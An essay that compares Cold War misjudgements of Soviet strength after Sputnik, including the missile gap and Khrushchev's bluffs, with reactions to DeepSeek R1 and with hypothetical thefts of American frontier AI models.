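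Sputnik did not surprise US intelligence. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* reports that the Eisenhower administration knew a Soviet satellite would probably reach orbit by the end of 1957. The American public was also less frightened than the newspapers suggested. In polls from an assessment published by NASA, only half of a sample in Washington and Chicago called Sputnik a blow to American prestige, and 60 percent expected the United States to make the next great advance. In another sample, 13 percent thought the country had fallen dangerously behind.

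Foreign opinion changed more. The US Information Agency (USIA), which ran American publicity abroad, reported within two weeks of Sputnik's launch that allies were worried about a shift in the military balance. According to NASA's summary of the report, near-hysteria in the United States had made them more anxious. The USIA's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (July 1959) reported that before Sputnik, people had thought the Soviet Union was a long way from challenging America in science and production, and that the launch had appeared to close the gap "at one stride".

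The effect varied by region. West Europeans still thought American technology was better in general, although they put the Soviet Union ahead in space. Indian opinion now held that the Soviet Union led the world in science. Most Africans who had a view thought the two sides were about equal in space, and some believed the balance of power had shifted to the East. The agency found that people almost everywhere took achievements in space as a sign of military power.

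In the summer of 1960 another USIA survey found that foreigners put the Soviet Union ahead. The administration kept it secret, but the press obtained it, and John F. Kennedy used it against Richard Nixon in that autumn's campaign. Kennedy (1960), in *Excerpts of Remarks by Senator John F. Kennedy*, told an audience in Illinois that friends and neutrals thought Russia was winning the race for world power and would widen its lead over the next ten years. TIME (1963) called the issue phony, arguing that people abroad who kept hearing Democrats complain of a missile gap had naturally told pollsters that Russia was stronger.

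The Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one throughout this period, and Sputnik did not change that. Early in 1958, American intelligence agencies put Soviet output at about 40 percent of America's in *Estimate of the World Situation*, a secret paper that the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published.

The same paper gives a good reason why sensible people were impressed anyway. By holding down consumption, the Soviet Union spent roughly as much on defence as the United States and invested about 85 percent as much in industry. Observers in 1958 therefore had good grounds to worry about Soviet power, although gross measures such as steel output encouraged people to overrate it. Soviet rockets would also expose American cities to attack sooner or later, and some allies already feared that the United States would then hesitate to defend them. People were wrong,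 however, to think that the cities were already exposed.

### How many missiles there were

In November 1957 a panel of private experts gave President Eisenhower a secret study known as the Gaither report. He had asked the panel that spring to look at civil defence, but the report also warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground by 1959. It urged him to build many more missiles and a national system of fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of the proposed spending. The report's main conclusions soon leaked, and three years later Kennedy was still attacking the administration for withholding the text.

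Official forecasts were also alarming. In December the CIA (1957) estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after it fielded its first ones, and 500 within two or three years. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* put the first deployment between mid-1958 and mid-1959, so the 500 could have been ready as early as mid-1960. Later estimates counted missiles on launchers, because a missile without a launcher is of little use in the first hours of a war.

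| Date of estimate | Main estimate for mid-1961 | Main estimate for mid-1963 | Air Force estimate for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 | About 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 | 91 |

The February 1960 estimate was too high by a factor of at least 35. It was cautious for its time, since the agencies no longer believed in a Soviet crash programme. The Air Force agreed, but it thought the Soviet Union wanted decisive military superiority and so expected a much larger force by 1963. By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that their joint estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, and their forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700 launchers.

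Parkinson and Potter trace the error mainly to a reasonable assumption by American analysts that the Soviet armed forces would deploy the SS-6 widely because engineers kept testing it. The analysts understood the rocket's capabilities but did not know that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to field only a few and wait for a smaller missile with storable fuel.

Some evidence went against the high estimates. In early 1960 a group of analysts reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could not confirm a single operational missile outside the test range. They attributed this to gaps in their photographs, since the U-2 spy plane had not flown over much of the country. But CIA analysts had also estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and it was much harder to explain how so many workers could have escaped notice.

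The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented from the September 1961 estimate (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, 1961), arguing partly that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". But a country can also act aggressively to exaggerate its strength, as Khrushchev was doing.

#### Photographs from orbit

A Soviet missile shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, which ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. In August a satellite of the secret CORONA programme returned the first usable photographs of the country from space. They were much less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. In December CORONA photographed an ICBM site for the first time, and by the following summer analysts could watch sites for the newer missile being built.

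Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told British and American officers in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax, and that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge programme that hardly existed. Penkovsky might have been wrong or sent to mislead them, so his word alone would not have settled the dispute, but it agreed with the photographs.

In September 1961, analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 and predicted 75 to 125 for mid-1963 (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The actual number in mid-1963 was 91. Seeing the sites improved the forecasts far more than four years of argument had. American Heritage concludes that there was a missile gap, but in America's favour.

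### Khrushchev and Berlin

In November 1958 Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, gave the Western powers six months to agree to end their occupation of West Berlin. On 5 February 1959, before the deadline passed, he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs and could strike "in any part of the world". The Soviet Union had not yet deployed any ICBMs, but a CIA paper that June accepted the claim of mass production as fact.

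Khrushchev's bluff was meant to make the United States doubt whether Berlin was worth the risk to its own cities. American analysts described Soviet propaganda as having "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". Khrushchev had no need to bluff Western Europe. By September 1961 the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries, and the analysts did not lower that number when they cut the ICBM estimate.

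Khrushchev gained little from his Berlin ultimatum. NATO stood together, and he let the deadline pass. He set another in June 1961 and withdrew that too. The Berlin Wall, built in August 1961, did stop East Germans from leaving, but that required only soldiers and barbed wire. The episode weakens any claim that perceived strength can substitute for real strength. A government that believed in the missile gap still refused to leave Berlin, perhaps because it cared about the city more than Khrushchev had expected.

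The bluff did make the crisis more dangerous. Bargaining theorists regard the incentive to exaggerate as a cause of war, and here it meant that neither side could trust what the other said about its forces. Soviet leaders may also have partly believed in their own rise. American analysts thought they did. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* attributes a harder Soviet line mainly to confidence gained from new weapons and scientific achievements. This is close to Wohlforth's explanation, though both are inferences about Soviet beliefs made from outside.

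### What the belief led to

The United States built missiles partly in response to a Soviet force that did not exist. The Air Force eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, solid-fuelled ICBMs that could wait in underground silos for years and launch within about a minute.

The satellite evidence arrived while the Kennedy administration was still deciding how large its ICBM force should be. According to an unsigned account on the history site Weapons and Warfare, the White House aide Carl Kaysen asked whether the plans rested on an exaggerated estimate, and whether so many American missiles might prompt a Soviet build-up. The administration set the force at 1,200 ICBMs anyway, about 13 times as many launchers as the Soviet Union had in mid-1963.

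The missile gap was only part of the cause. Work on Minuteman had begun before Sputnik, and the missile was cheaper and safer than the ones it replaced, so the Air Force would have bought many anyway. But Kennedy had campaigned on the gap, which probably left him less free to choose a smaller force.

The Soviet Union then did what Kaysen had feared. In 1962 Khrushchev tried to put medium-range missiles in Cuba, which many historians explain partly as a quick way to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, partly in response to an American lead that the false belief in Soviet superiority had helped to create.

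Other consequences of Sputnik served the United States better. In 1958 Congress created NASA, which put people on the Moon in 1969. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958, providing roughly a billion dollars for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. Supporters of federal school funding had failed for years to pass a bill, and they got the votes because of Sputnik. These responses also had more basis in fact than the missile programme did, since the Soviet Union was ahead in large rockets.

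The Moon programme also changed the perceived balance. Goldhamer (1977), in *The US-Soviet Strategic Balance as seen from London and Paris*, read 26 years of The Economist and Le Monde to see which side was thought stronger in nuclear weapons. He found that Western opinion had often rated the Soviet Union higher when American superiority was greatest. American success in space then led Western observers to rate the United States higher, just as the Soviet Union was overtaking it in ICBMs. In both periods, people judged each side's missiles by its success in space and were wrong about which side was ahead.

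### DeepSeek and January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked through problems step by step before answering. It did about as well on mathematics and coding tests as o1, which OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. On 26 January the American venture investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", as quoted in Fortune (2025).

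The next day Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, cutting the company's value by $593 billion. No company had ever lost so much in a day, according to the Reuters article *US exceptionalism has a flipside* (Westbrook, 2025). DeepSeek said it had matched American models with much less computing power, and investors concluded that the world would need fewer chips. The shares recovered almost 9 percent the following day but were still 6 percent down on the year, according to MoneyWeek's *China's DeepSeek AI is a 'Sputnik moment' for the US*.

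The share price reflected investors' expectations of Nvidia's future profits, not American power. If R1 had made advanced AI cheap, American companies that buy chips and their customers would have benefited.

Later evidence has weakened two beliefs that spread that week. The first was that frontier AI no longer needed many chips. DeepSeek's widely repeated figure of less than $6 million covered only the final training run of the model R1 was built on, not earlier research and experiments. American companies went on to spend far more on data centres, and Chinese developers still complain of a chip shortage. The second belief was that China had caught up, but in 2026 most estimates still put Chinese models four to seven months behind.

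Yet people who thought in 2024 that China was years behind were right to revise that view after R1. USIA described a similar correction in 1959, when it wrote that people had greatly underrated Soviet science before Sputnik. Such a shock can correct an old error, create a new one, or do both, and it can take a long time to tell which has happened.

Unlike Sputnik, which was the first satellite, R1 matched a level that an American company had already reached. Anyone could also download and test R1, whereas nobody outside the Soviet government could inspect its missiles.

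### If the theft stays secret

A stolen frontier model could be as open to inspection as R1 or as hidden as the SS-6 force, depending on who knows about the theft.

If China steals a model and nobody else knows, the United States will overestimate its lead. Chinese leaders have a reason to keep it that way, because they would prefer Washington to feel comfortable about its defences. The Soviet Union may have had a similar aim in 1956, when its defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, told an American reporter that the United States overestimated Soviet air power, a most unusual thing for a Soviet spokesman to say. Goldhamer thinks Zhukov wanted the Americans to build fewer bombers, and they did cut B-52 production afterwards.

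The American error would be largest on the day of the theft and then shrink. Once China's own models caught up with the stolen one, probably within about six months, American estimates would be accurate again, even if no one had noticed the mistake. Until then, an American government that thought it alone could find certain software flaws might press harder in a crisis.

China could misjudge the balance too. Its leaders would compare the stolen model with the American models they knew about, and might not know that the company they stole it from was already running a better one internally. They might also assume that the model had strengthened their armed forces before those forces had learned to use it effectively.

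### If only the victim finds out

An American government that discovered the theft and kept quiet would probably overestimate China. Its analysts would know what the model could do, because they would have the same model, but they would have to guess how many copies China was running, who was using them and for what. Analysts in 1957 were in the same position when they projected 500 Soviet missiles from a rocket they had seen.

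Guesses about how many copies of a stolen model China could run would vary widely. A tenth of China's chips could run about 320,000 copies of a large model on long tasks, and all of them could run 3.2 million. An analyst asked for the worst case would use the larger number, although no government would stop all its other AI work to run one stolen model. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, defended a lower missile forecast by saying that analysts now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senators suspected him of changing the method to hide the problem, and an official who gave a modest estimate after a theft could expect the same suspicion.

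China would make the opposite mistake. Unaware that Washington knew, it would overestimate the surprise it could achieve and underestimate how many flaws American engineers had quietly fixed. This might tempt it into an attack much less likely to work than it thought.

Allies and the American public would go on believing in the old lead until news of the theft came out, as it probably would. The Gaither report leaked within weeks and the 1960 survey leaked during an election campaign, and both leaks helped people who wanted more spending or a new president. By the time the theft became public, the model might be obsolete, but the headlines would describe the secret loss of America's best AI. Voters could easily overestimate China after the theft had stopped giving it any advantage.

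### If the thief shows off the model

China could instead release the model, or sell access to it, as its own achievement. Most foreigners would then credit Chinese researchers with building a frontier model and overestimate China in other areas too, just as Sputnik led people to revise their opinion of Soviet industry, education and society in general. Such opinions matter because they can influence which side people choose. In 1960 a Singapore merchant told the Associated Press, in a remark that Kennedy quoted, "We intend to be on the winning side." A government choosing whose AI to build its public services on might think the same way.

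The developer would probably recognise its own model's answers and say so. Others might not believe the accusation, since the United States already accuses Chinese firms of distillation and China denies it. Proving the theft might also require the developer to reveal secrets it would rather keep. American officials who were sure of the theft could wrongly conclude that Chinese laboratories can only steal. Those laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier, and a government that dismissed them would be unprepared for their next model.

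Displaying the model would also have disadvantages for China. It would lose the chance of surprise, and it might provoke the United States, which has about seven times its computing power, into a response like NASA and the Minuteman programme. China would then have to produce a successor within months to keep up the impression. Khrushchev had the same difficulty, and kept making claims about Soviet missiles until satellite photographs disproved them.

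China might also bluff that it has a stolen model, and a company with poor logs couldn't prove otherwise.

### How quickly beliefs correct themselves

Someone who doubts that any of this matters could argue that a mistaken belief about stolen AI would last only weeks. Nvidia's shares started to recover after one day, and AI models are much easier to test than missiles were in 1957. Independent evaluators can measure a released model within days, several organisations track how far China lags behind, and investors lose money if they stay wrong.

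That is a fair account of models that the public can use, but it doesn't cover a stolen model that a military unit runs in secret, which wouldn't appear in any ranking. Satellites can photograph data centres as they photographed missile sites, so governments can estimate a rival's computing power fairly well, but they can't tell from the photographs which weights the chips are running.

The Cold War evidence also suggests that mistaken opinions are slow to change even when good information is available. USIA reported in 1959 that American satellites had restored some confidence, but not the pre-Sputnik belief in a wide American lead. Foreigners still put the Soviet Union ahead in the summer of 1960, almost three years after the launch. When the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced on 21 October 1961 that the United States was not behind in missiles, neither The Economist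 nor Le Monde paid much attention, according to Goldhamer. The Economist, which had greeted Sputnik as proof of "a majestic Soviet superiority", did not say that ICBMs were rare on both sides until 1962.

Goldhamer gives several reasons for this. Journalists reported new weapons as though they were already in service, and treated the side that was growing faster as the side that was ahead. American generals and politicians could win budgets and elections by describing their country as weak, while Soviet spokesmen almost never described theirs that way. These reasons have parallels in AI. A test result makes news long before an army or a factory has used the model, and American companies that want public money or looser rules have reason to stress how close China is.

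A mistaken belief can also affect decisions before anyone corrects it. American officials knew by September 1961 that the missile gap was false, but they still went ahead with a large missile force, and hundreds of Minuteman missiles remain in their silos today. In a crisis over Taiwan, overestimating or underestimating China's cyber forces for a few weeks could decide whether either side backed down.
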